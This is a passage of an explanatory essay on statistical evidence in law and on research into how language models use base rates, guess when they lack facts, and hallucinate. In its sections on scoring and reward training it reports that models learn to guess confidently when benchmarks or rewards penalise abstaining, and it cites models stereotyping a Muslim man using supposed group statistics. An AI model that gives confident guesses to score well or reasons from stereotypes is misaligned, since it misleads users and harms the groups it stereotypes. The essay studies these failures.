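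The main difficulty is saying which causal connections count. A motive is evidence because it helps cause a crime, so causes of an event must count as well as its effects. But a large fleet is also a cause of sorts, since a company with more cabs on the road will have more accidents. Luck doesn't cleanly separate these cases either, because a witness who is often wrong may be lucky to be right on a given night.

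Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. But a court that relied on Blue Bus running 70% of the area's buses would have blamed it anyway, because that figure would have been the same. Similarly, a woman who believes that she has lost the lottery because the odds are long would believe it even if she held the winning ticket, but she would not if she had read the results in the newspaper. Enoch and Fisher (2015), in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, treat sensitivity as necessary for knowledge and use its absence to explain why statistical evidence is inferior.

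Critics object that people seem to know things through insensitive beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it has reached the basement. She seems to know this, but she would have believed it even if the bag had snagged on the way down. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that the law should instead require safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend sensitivity against Pardo, question the value of safety, and doubt that theories of knowledge should have much influence on legal policy.

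Martin Smith, another philosopher, says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If the witness reports a blue bus and the bus was some other colour, her false report needs an explanation, such as poor light or a lie. If Blue Bus runs 70% of the buses and another company's bus caused the harm, nothing needs explaining, because other companies run the remaining 30%. A winning lottery ticket needs no special explanation either. Smith can also keep the step that Kyburg gave up, because evidence that gives normic support to each of several claims gives it to all of them together.

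A drawback of Smith's account is that it can favour the less probable claim. It allows a fallible witness to justify a verdict that a rate of 99.9% could not. If an innocent man's DNA profile happens to match the one from a crime scene, the match may be a coincidence that needs no more explanation than a lottery win. It is therefore unclear whether a DNA match alone could ever support a conviction on this account, even when the chance of a coincidence is tiny.

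### The reply that a high probability is enough

Some philosophers and lawyers think a high enough probability justifies a verdict, and that the feeling against such verdicts has some source other than their being unjustified. A simple argument for this view is that such verdicts lead to fewer mistakes. In 1,000 Blue Bus cases where the court knows only the company's share, finding against Blue Bus every time gives about 300 wrong verdicts, compared with about 700 if the court finds for it every time.

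The probability needed to justify a conclusion depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and let *p* be the probability of guilt. Conviction then does less expected harm than acquittal when 10 × (1 − *p*) is smaller than *p*, or when *p* is above 10/11 (about 91%). On this view, Cohen's spectator could lose a civil case at 50.1%, but a criminal court would need a much higher probability to convict.

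People may object to such verdicts because of the incentives they create. If courts made every spectator pay, including those who had already paid at the gate, nobody would have a reason to pay at the gate. If Blue Bus had to pay for every accident that nobody could trace, its smaller competitors would pay for none of them and would have less reason to drive carefully. Enoch and colleagues gave incentives an important role. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they say that their explanation in terms of knowledge was never meant to justify the law's practice by itself. Incentives matter to which rules courts should adopt, but they don't make it any less likely that Blue Bus's bus caused the harm.

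The feeling may also be an error. People who neglect base rates find a vivid report more convincing than a number, and jurors may do the same. It may instead be a reasonable suspicion about the evidence. A claimant who offers only the company's share of the buses may have avoided checking the drivers' logs, and a court that notices this should lower its estimate. The verdict would then be wrong because the probability is no longer 70%, and courts could still be right to rely on probability.

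### A stated probability and an assertion

Both sides accept the sentence "There is a 70% chance that the bus belonged to Blue Bus." They disagree about whether that figure could ever justify the claim "The bus belonged to Blue Bus", or a verdict that depends on it. So a base rate from a sensible reference class can justify stating a probability, even if it can't justify asserting that the event occurred.

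Both sides would reject the inference in the trafficking example, where the man's chance of arrest is about one in a million. The model would do better to give the probability instead, but that helps only if the figure is roughly right.

### Models that are given the rate

When a question supplies all the numbers, recent models make few mistakes. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested six model configurations, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each problem stated a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the accuracy of a test. For a test with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%, respectively.

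Jhang measured how steeply the models' answers rose with the base rate. A slope of 1 is correct, and 0 means the base rate had no effect. When the models gave a single estimate, their slopes were close to 1 and their errors were small. Jhang reported this part of the study without formal hypothesis tests because preliminary tests had shown near-perfect results in every configuration. By contrast, *CogBias* cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

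The layout of the problem probably helped. In a small follow-up, Jhang put the figures into short stories. GPT-4o mini's answers were off by an average of 10.9 percentage points. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had done well in the main test, was off by an average of 29.9. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised GPT-4o mini's average error to 19.3 points but lowered Qwen's to 18.3. Asking GPT-4o mini to set out the starting probability and the effect of the evidence cut its average error to 6.4 points. Each average comes from only four problems, so the exact figures are unreliable, and the follow-up didn't include the strongest models.

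In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. At first, GPT-4o typically gave a 73% chance that the man was the doctor, and Claude about 67%. The researchers then said that one of the two had performed surgery, and asked the models to estimate what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses do so. In at least 99% of trials, the models answered that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. On that assumption, whoever performed the surgery is certainly the doctor, and the base rate no longer matters. The models gave probabilities close to 100%, but often slightly lower.

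In a later experiment, the same models did a similar task about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated "Person X", who had heard that a man and a woman both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were between 3 and 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used base rates too. But if nurses never perform surgery, as the models had almost always said in the earlier experiment, then both people must be doctors, and Person X is wrong to call the man more likely. The low ratings for accuracy may therefore be consistent with the models' own figures.

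### Models that have to supply the rate

The trafficking question gives no numbers, so a model would have to estimate the rate from its stored knowledge. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 178 statistics that a model is unlikely to have read. They come from public data on jobs, company finance and health, filtered by up to three random conditions. One is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Each added condition had to change the average by at least 5%, so using the wrong reference class would give a noticeably wrong answer.

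The models gave a range of possible values with probabilities attached, and the researchers compared the centre of that range with an estimate from a small random sample of records. The estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than one from five records on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the jobs questions. Against 30 records, it was more accurate on 38%, 51% and 9%. Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's estimate is worth about five records. Combining the model's estimate with real data usually gave a better result than the data alone.

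Every model in the study tended to overestimate, and its stated uncertainty was a poor guide to its accuracy. Changing the system prompt, the temperature or how the questions were asked made little difference. The study doesn't show how much a current model would overestimate the rate of a rare event such as an arrest, because it tested models from 2025 or earlier and many of its questions concerned averages such as salaries and cholesterol levels.

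A model may also estimate how often something appears in text instead of how often it happens. *MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model acting as a doctor with a system that calculates probabilities separately. The language model did much worse on rare diseases, which the paper attributes to the model giving too much probability to diseases that appear more often in medical writing.

*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six leading models, includes a case much closer to the trafficking example. A model had to continue a story about a Muslim man who walks into a convenience store with a backpack. Its written reasoning considered which events were statistically plausible, citing patterns in the news and in reported incidents. Of the reasoning traces that led to stereotyped answers, 34.2% cited a supposed statistic about the group as evidence, sometimes calling it a "base rate".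 News reports can't supply that rate because they omit the shop visits in which nothing happens.

### Everyday likelihoods

Most everyday inferences come with no statistics. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) studied inferences such as "There was an accident on the highway, so traffic was worse than usual." The conclusion is likely, but the premise doesn't entail it.

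The researchers built 210 items, each pairing a situation with a possible effect. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each effect from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, then rated each item 30 times on the same scale. They included Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

The models' ratings largely matched people's for effects that people found very likely or very unlikely. They differed for the effects in between because the models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 gave such ratings most often, but even it rarely gave one at the very centre. When new groups of people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings closely matched the original ones across the whole scale (correlations of 0.98 and 0.97), so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the difference between models and people. Giving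 the models more room to reason about the same 30 items didn't significantly change any model's median rating.

In 90 of 100 reasoning traces that Kamath and colleagues read, the model mentioned other things that could have happened. For example, Kimi K2 had to judge whether someone with a flat bicycle tyre had pumped air into it. It called pumping the tyre the most common and logical action, then added that the person might have replaced the tyre or taken the bike to a shop. Listing these alternatives doesn't show how likely they are.

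The study compares models with people, and the true frequencies are unknown. People disagreed most about the items in the middle of the likelihood scale, and they never closely agreed that an item's likelihood was medium. A model that avoids the middle could therefore sometimes be closer to the truth. Still, we would expect overgeneralised inferences to come from a tendency to treat what usually follows as nearly certain.

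### Connections without evidence

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. They gave each of three tasks to about 100 people and to nine models, which answered it 100 times.

In the first task, participants read about the behaviour of two groups of animals and chose which group to pick a teammate from. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion was the same. The proportions also matched in the investment task, where participants read news about two companies, with 16 good and 8 bad items for one and 8 and 4 for the other. The last task described suspicious coincidences. In one, emails between a manager's boss and a coworker increase sharply the day before the manager learns that she won't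 be promoted. Participants rated how likely the coworker was to be connected with the decision, from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

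A slight preference for the larger group is defensible, although Mai and colleagues treat an even split between the groups as the correct result. Someone who began by treating every possible proportion of good deeds as equally likely would estimate 67.9% for the larger group and 66.7% for the smaller, because more evidence moves the estimate further from 50%. A model that consistently acted on this small difference would choose the larger group nearly every time. The 100 model answers also all come from one model, while the human answers come from different people, so the gap of 31 percentage points probably exaggerates how differently the model and the people judged the evidence.

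The models' choices in a follow-up are harder to excuse, because the larger group had a slightly worse record, with 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones against the smaller group's 9 and 4. GPT-4o chose the smaller group only 22% of the time, and GPT-5.2 only 31%. When both groups had the same number of statements but clearly different proportions, these models chose the better group about 70% of the time. So they could use proportions, but the amount of favourable text often outweighed them. A model that treats frequent reports of arrests as a reason to believe a particular arrest happened may be making a similar mistake.

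The models also responded to evidence about the coincidences. Four models gave average ratings between 4.6 and 6.2 when they had only the coincidence to go on. Their averages fell to about 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to between 6.6 and 7.0 when records proved one. A 4, meaning "uncertain", isn't clearly the right rating for the coincidence alone, since a burst of emails just before a decision is some evidence of a connection. But GPT-5.2's average of 6.24 in that case is closer to its rating for proof than to 4.

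Asking the models to reason step by step helped somewhat, but on average they still chose the smaller group 20 percentage points less often than people did, and the smaller company 6 points less often. They also still rated the coincidences 11% higher than people did.

For the animals and companies, Mai and colleagues also reminded the model to count good and bad statements, compare the proportions and ignore the totals. For the coincidences, they reminded it to consider other explanations and acknowledge uncertainty. They then compared the internal activity of three small open models with and without the reminder, using sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into features that people can often interpret. In the animal task, the reminder increased the activity of features for bad behaviour by 9 to 17%. In the coincidence task, features for weighing evidence and considering alternatives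 became more active, and features for details of the story became less active.

Finally, the researchers tried to produce the effect without the reminder. They took the ten features that had changed most and added a scaled version of those changes to the model's internal state as it wrote its answer.

| Model | Chose the smaller group, before and after | Rating of a connection, before and after |
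|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17% → 35% | 5.94 → 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% → 57% | 4.14 → 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% → 32% | 5.12 → 4.04 |

The quality of the answers fell by about 5%. The change suggests that these features influence the judgments rather than merely accompany them. However, a lower rating is an improvement only when the evidence is weak. An adjustment that makes a model more doubtful about everything would also lower its rating when records prove the connection, and we can't tell from these figures whether the model's judgment improved or it only became more doubtful.

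## Why do models fall back on the typical answer when they lack the fact?

A language model that lacks a stored fact still computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software still picks one. Unless the model has learned to abstain, it guesses, and its guesses are seldom random. Researchers were studying where such guesses come from before ChatGPT existed.

### A guess from the wording

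BERT, a model Google released in 2018, predicts words blanked out of a sentence. In 2019 researchers gave it sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___", and it completed enough of them correctly that people suggested using language models as stores of facts. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* whether BERT was recalling the facts or guessing them.

The 2019 test, called LAMA, covers 41 relations, such as place of birth and citizenship. Its answers bunch together, and in an average relation the most common answer is right for 22% of the questions. Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same relations but with each answer appearing equally often. A model that recalled the facts would have spread its answers out on the new test, but BERT hardly did.

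| Average over the relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the most common right answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions with one of the five most common right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Share of BERT's answers taken up by its five favourites | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's answers that were right | 30.4% | 16.5% |

Always giving the most common answer, without knowing any individual facts, would have scored 22% on LAMA, so BERT's 30% was less impressive than it looked. The same strategy scores under 2% on WIKI-UNI. BERT's 16.5% there means that it made some use of the names, although a Swedish-sounding name can help it answer correctly even when it has stored nothing about the person.

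Cao and colleagues then removed the names altogether. They gave BERT "___ was born in ___" and recorded its probabilities for the second blank. With nobody named, those probabilities can only reflect what usually follows "was born in". The researchers compared them with BERT's answers about named people on WIKI-UNI. In more than half of the relations the correlation was above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They called this "guided guessing", because the wording supplies a spread of likely answers and the name only shifts it somewhat. The correlation covers a whole relation at a time, so it can't show which particular answers were guesses. (Saynova and colleagues' later method, which swaps the name for "he" or "she", looks at single answers.)

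The wording of a question could even matter more than its meaning. Cao and colleagues tested questions about where people had worked, and accuracy was 11% with the phrase "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in". The second phrase refers to the wrong fact, but the places that usually follow it happened to fit the test's answers better.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to trace such guesses to the training text. Retraining models on altered text would test this directly but is too expensive, so they compared closely matched cases that differed in how often words occurred together in BERT's training text. They estimated that BERT-base, the smaller version, was about 12 percentage points more likely to give an answer if it was the one most often found with the phrase in the prompt, and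 about 19 points more likely if it was the one most often found in the same sentence as the person or thing in question. Having the exact sentence in the training text added only about 3 points. These estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the word counts and the answers, which they acknowledge nobody can test.

An answer can be typical of the question or of the name. Elazar and colleagues say that if the training text never mentioned Enrico Fermi's birthplace, a good model should use his Italian name to guess Rome, his actual birthplace, rather than pick a city at random. But they criticized BERT for relying on such associations for facts that were in its training text.

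### Averages before individuals

Real training text is too messy to show when a model learns what, so Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, invented about 64,000 people. Each had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, subject of study, employer and current city. The researchers drew every attribute at random, so none gave any clue to another.

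The researchers then generated biographies by filling in sentence templates and shuffling the order of the sentences. For each person, they held out five of the 25 templates for each attribute and tested the model only on those, so it couldn't do well by repeating sentences from its training data. The model was tiny, with 44 million parameters, and its training included about 32 biographies of each person.

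Training tries to reduce a quantity called loss. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so it is zero for complete confidence in the right answer and large for confidence in a wrong one. Now imagine a model that knows how common every subject of study is but nothing about any individual. The best it can do is to give each subject a probability equal to its share of the population. Its average loss is then the entropy of that distribution:

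H = −Σ p × ln p

With 100 equally common subjects, each *p* is 1%, and *H* is ln 100, or about 4.6. Zucchet and colleagues call this the "no knowledge" baseline. A model can get below it only by learning something about individuals.

Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was, and its loss fell to the baseline.
2. The loss stayed at the baseline for a long time. The more people there were, the longer this lasted, almost in proportion.
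3. The model began to connect names with attributes, and its loss fell below the baseline.

Early in training, the model predicted an attribute mostly from the words that showed which attribute was coming and hardly used the person's name. This resembles what Cao and colleagues found in BERT. During the long second phase, the model gradually built the connections that carry information from the name to the answer. To check that building these connections caused the delay, the researchers copied the pattern of connections from a trained model into a new model before training it, and the second phase disappeared.

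They also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. At first its loss on them matched the baseline, as it should have. Soon after the model began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline.

Overconfidence in a guess raises a model's average loss. Suppose the model has to guess a stranger's subject from 100 equally likely ones. If it gives one subject a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other 99, its pick will be right one time in a hundred. Its average loss will be 0.01 × −ln(0.9) + 0.99 × −ln(0.1/99), or about 6.8, compared with 4.6 if it gives every subject 1%.

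Early in training, the model had not learned about any individuals, so it predicted the base rate for everyone. After it had learned about tens of thousands of people, its predictions about everyone else were worse than before, though it was still less confident about them than about the people it had learned. Zucchet and colleagues think these errors may be a counterpart of accurate recall in current models. They leave open which of the learned people influence a prediction about an unknown one.

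The missing facts are also hard to add later. When the researchers trained the finished model on new people, within a few hundred steps it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones, before it learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this.

All subjects and cities in the experiment were about equally common, so the model had no typical answer to fall back on. The results therefore show how unjustified confidence can arise during training, but not that models become confident in the most common answer.

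### The best blind guess

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage largely determines how a model answers when it lacks a fact.

Some of the fine-tuning questions will be about things the model never learned in pretraining. It can't easily learn to answer each one correctly, because it has no stored knowledge to connect the question with the answer. It can still reduce its loss by finding a single spread of answers that does as well as possible over all of these questions together. Kang and colleagues write this as

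P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

Here *P(y)* is a probability for each possible answer *y*, *sᵢ* is the training target for question *i*, and *L* is the loss. The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, and "argmin" picks the *P* that makes the total smallest. The question does not appear on the right-hand side, so the result is the same for every unfamiliar question. The researchers call this result an intelligent "blind guess" and hypothesize that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

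When a model can't tell which answer is right, it minimizes the usual training loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often that answer is right among such questions. Suppose a model can't answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to 70 of them is "yes". Giving "yes" a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. At 70% the loss is 0.61, the lowest possible, and at 99% it is 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model towards 70%. But if the software always picks the likeliest token, the model will answer "yes" to every such question, and the reader won't see the 30% probability it gave to "no".

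Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they showed the model a few worked examples before fine-tuning it, then checked how badly it answered the question.

Their first test used MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, A to D. They fine-tuned two copies of the model that differed only in the unfamiliar questions they were trained on. The right answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters for both copies. The right answers to the unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly for the first copy, but were half B and half C for the second. When tested on new questions, both copies favoured the right letter if the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter and the second's towards half B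 and half C.

For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers, the researchers fine-tuned three copies:

- One learned the true answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- Another learned to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions and the true answer to the rest. It increasingly said "I don't know" as questions became less familiar.
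- The control learned just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions. It abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The control shows that practising "I don't know" isn't enough unless the model practises it on questions it can't answer. The copy trained only on true answers shows that a training set without errors can still teach a model to guess. Each time the model is trained on a confident answer to a question beyond its knowledge, it learns to answer such questions confidently.

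Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. A model's training data might include information about the town and its police but nothing about the week in question. The researchers also fine-tuned each model for a single task, so we don't know how closely their account fits a general assistant trained in several stages.

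### When guessing pays

Fine-tuning can also use rewards instead of example answers. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the model tries an answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to give answers that score well. When the model lacks the fact, its best guess is whatever answer earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues compared two scoring rules. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 under one rule and 0 under the other. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

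2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

| Chance of being right | Expected reward | If abstaining earns −3 | If abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guess among four options) | −1.75 | Guess | Abstain |
| 50% | −0.5 | Guess | Abstain |
| 60% | 0 | Guess | No difference |
| 80% | +1 | Guess | Answer |

If abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. If abstaining isn't penalized, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 60%. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first rule increasingly guessed at random, while those trained under the second increasingly abstained.

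A penalty for errors discourages guesses that are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't discourage a model from always giving the common answer, as long as that answer is right often enough. Suppose that 80% of the claims about events in a training set are true, and the model knows nothing about any of them. Under the same scoring, answering "true" every time scores an average of +1 per claim, while abstaining scores 0.

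For longer answers, people can't score every attempt, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. The reward model also falls back on a default judgment when an answer is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were right, using familiar examples that were half right and half wrong. When the unfamiliar training examples were all right answers, the reward model learned to approve unfamiliar answers whether or not they were right, and when they were all wrong answers, it learned to reject unfamiliar answers.

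A reward model that gives high scores to unfamiliar claims will train the main model to invent more of them, so Kang and colleagues trained a cautious reward model on Llama's own answers, which are mostly wrong when the subject is unfamiliar to Llama. They compared it with one trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which has more factual knowledge. They then used an automatic checker to measure the proportion of the main model's claims that were true.

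| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example texts | 47% | 45% |
| Rewards from the ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Rewards from the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet series, the model trained by imitation described a furry yellow dog who lives with a little boy called Jimmy. It had apparently made up a plausible children's programme to fit the title. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that the programme was a series of short films featuring puppets.

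### The statistical argument

Kalai and colleagues ask what any model must do if it has learned the distribution of language well, rather than how particular models behave.

Their argument compares writing a valid answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

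error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the training text and the model's own writing contain statements that the judge would accept. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

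Suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday and gives each of the 365 days the same probability. There are 364 wrong days, so the cut-off is 1/364, and each day's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects every day, including the right one, and is wrong about half of the mixture. If "I don't know" is not counted as a valid answer, the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess at her birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

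Pretraining teaches a model to continue text the way it usually continues. "She was born on" is usually followed by a date, so the model produces a date rather than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that errors are inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never make one. But that program would predict ordinary text poorly, and so would be badly calibrated in their sense. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, notes that developers' training after pretraining reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration.

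For facts that follow no pattern, how often a pretrained model makes such errors should depend on the "singleton rate", the proportion of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. An idea of Alan Turing's implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text will belong to people who don't appear in the sample. A calibrated model will produce dates for those people too, and nearly all will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect such a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

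The theorem itself is a little weaker, because it subtracts terms for the number of possible errors and the size of the sample:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the singleton rate is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples must have an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples, the lower bound is only about 8%.

The theory fits countries' capitals well, since they appear many times in training text and models rarely get them wrong. It fits references to books and articles less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that publications are usually mentioned several times, so they should have a low singleton rate, yet models have often invented references. They suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles. This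 doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum error rate, but it means that a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but graders following its instructions could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

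Accuracy can be misleading, as an example from the 2026 paper shows. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on every SimpleQA question. Each model first answered once in the normal way. For comparison, each model also answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The rates of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point.

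| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds, but a company that chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the version with the check for all four models.

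Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score it. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the 75% penalty as 2.) Kang's rule of +2, −3 and 0 is the same scheme with a threshold of 60%.

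When the researchers added such instructions to SimpleQA, the four models abstained more at higher thresholds, and the check improved every model's score. At a threshold of zero, the check used a different procedure, choosing the better of two answers. The models were still far too confident. Without the check, every model scored below zero at the 75% and 90% thresholds, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

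ScienceAlert discussed the proposal under the heading "The solution that would break everything". The obvious worry is that people want answers, and in the experiment Gemini 3 Pro's right answers fell by ten percentage points while its wrong answers fell by nineteen. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors do, so Kalai and colleagues would rather state the penalty than fix one for everybody. They concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so good results on such a test may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Their scoring also has no category for a tentative answer such as "I would guess Rome".

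It is also unclear how much benchmarks contribute to guessing in today's models. Tallying their scoring rules shows which answers they reward, but not how strongly those rules affect what companies build. Kang's experiments give better evidence that rewards change behaviour, although only in one small model. Rewards used in training can also encourage guessing. In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's computer science department, the researcher Mehul Damani says that standard training gives models no incentive to express uncertainty, so they learn to guess.

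### From birthplaces to arrests

Most of these experiments use questions about a missing attribute, such as a birthplace or a date, which always have a true answer. But a claim that police arrested somebody may be false, so applying the findings to the trafficking example is an extrapolation.

The main theorem gives no useful minimum error rate for yes-or-no questions. Such a question has one valid answer and one possible error, so the formula subtracts |V|/|E| = 1, and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for questions with a fixed set of options. With two options, a model's error rate must be at least that of the best classifier its type of model could provide. That limit depends on what the type of model can represent, not on which facts are missing from the training text.

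The incentive argument applies more easily, since GPT-4o had no way to abstain in the Wuxi test. But the incentive explains only why a model gives a verdict, not why GPT-4o's verdict was that the arrests had happened.

A model that relied on true base rates would have answered "no", because most towns have no trafficking arrest in a given week. Models probably go by how often things appear in text instead, which is the explanation *MoBayes* gives for rare diseases. A model trained on many reports of arrests will have learned that when a sentence names a town, its police and some traffickers, an arrest usually follows. This would be guided guessing of the kind that Cao and colleagues found, with the guidance coming from the wording of the claim itself.

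Kang's experiment with reward models comes closest to testing the step, because those models judged whether an answer was right. Their default judgment depended on whether the unfamiliar examples in training had been true or false. If claim checking works the same way, a model would tend to accept new claims it couldn't verify if most such claims in its training had been true, and reject them if most had been false. The experiment used answers to exam and trivia questions, though, not reports of recent events.

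A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on claims about events it can't know about, varying the proportion of true claims between copies, and then ask every copy to judge the same claims about new events. If copies trained on a higher proportion of true claims judged more of the new claims true, that would support applying Kang's account to events. If all the copies accepted ordinary-sounding claims and rejected strange-sounding ones, the habit would more likely come from pretraining, and changing the fine-tuning examples would do less to remove it.

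## Why can a familiar conclusion outweigh the text in front of the model?

Models guess when they lack a fact, but they can also ignore a text that should settle the question. Suppose a user pastes in a company's staff handbook and asks whether employees may carry unused holiday into next year. The handbook doesn't mention the subject, but the model has read many others that allow it, so it answers "yes". McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, warned of errors like this and designed the experiments that most later work builds on.

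### True conclusions that don't follow

McKenna and colleagues used 1,784 pairs of short sentences from the Levy/Holt dataset. Each pair has a premise and a conclusion about the same two things, and the model must judge whether the premise entails the conclusion. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one that could apply to the same kinds of things. The Bush premise became "George Bush resided in Texas". Living in Texas doesn't imply being a politician, so the right answer is now "no", even though the conclusion is still true.

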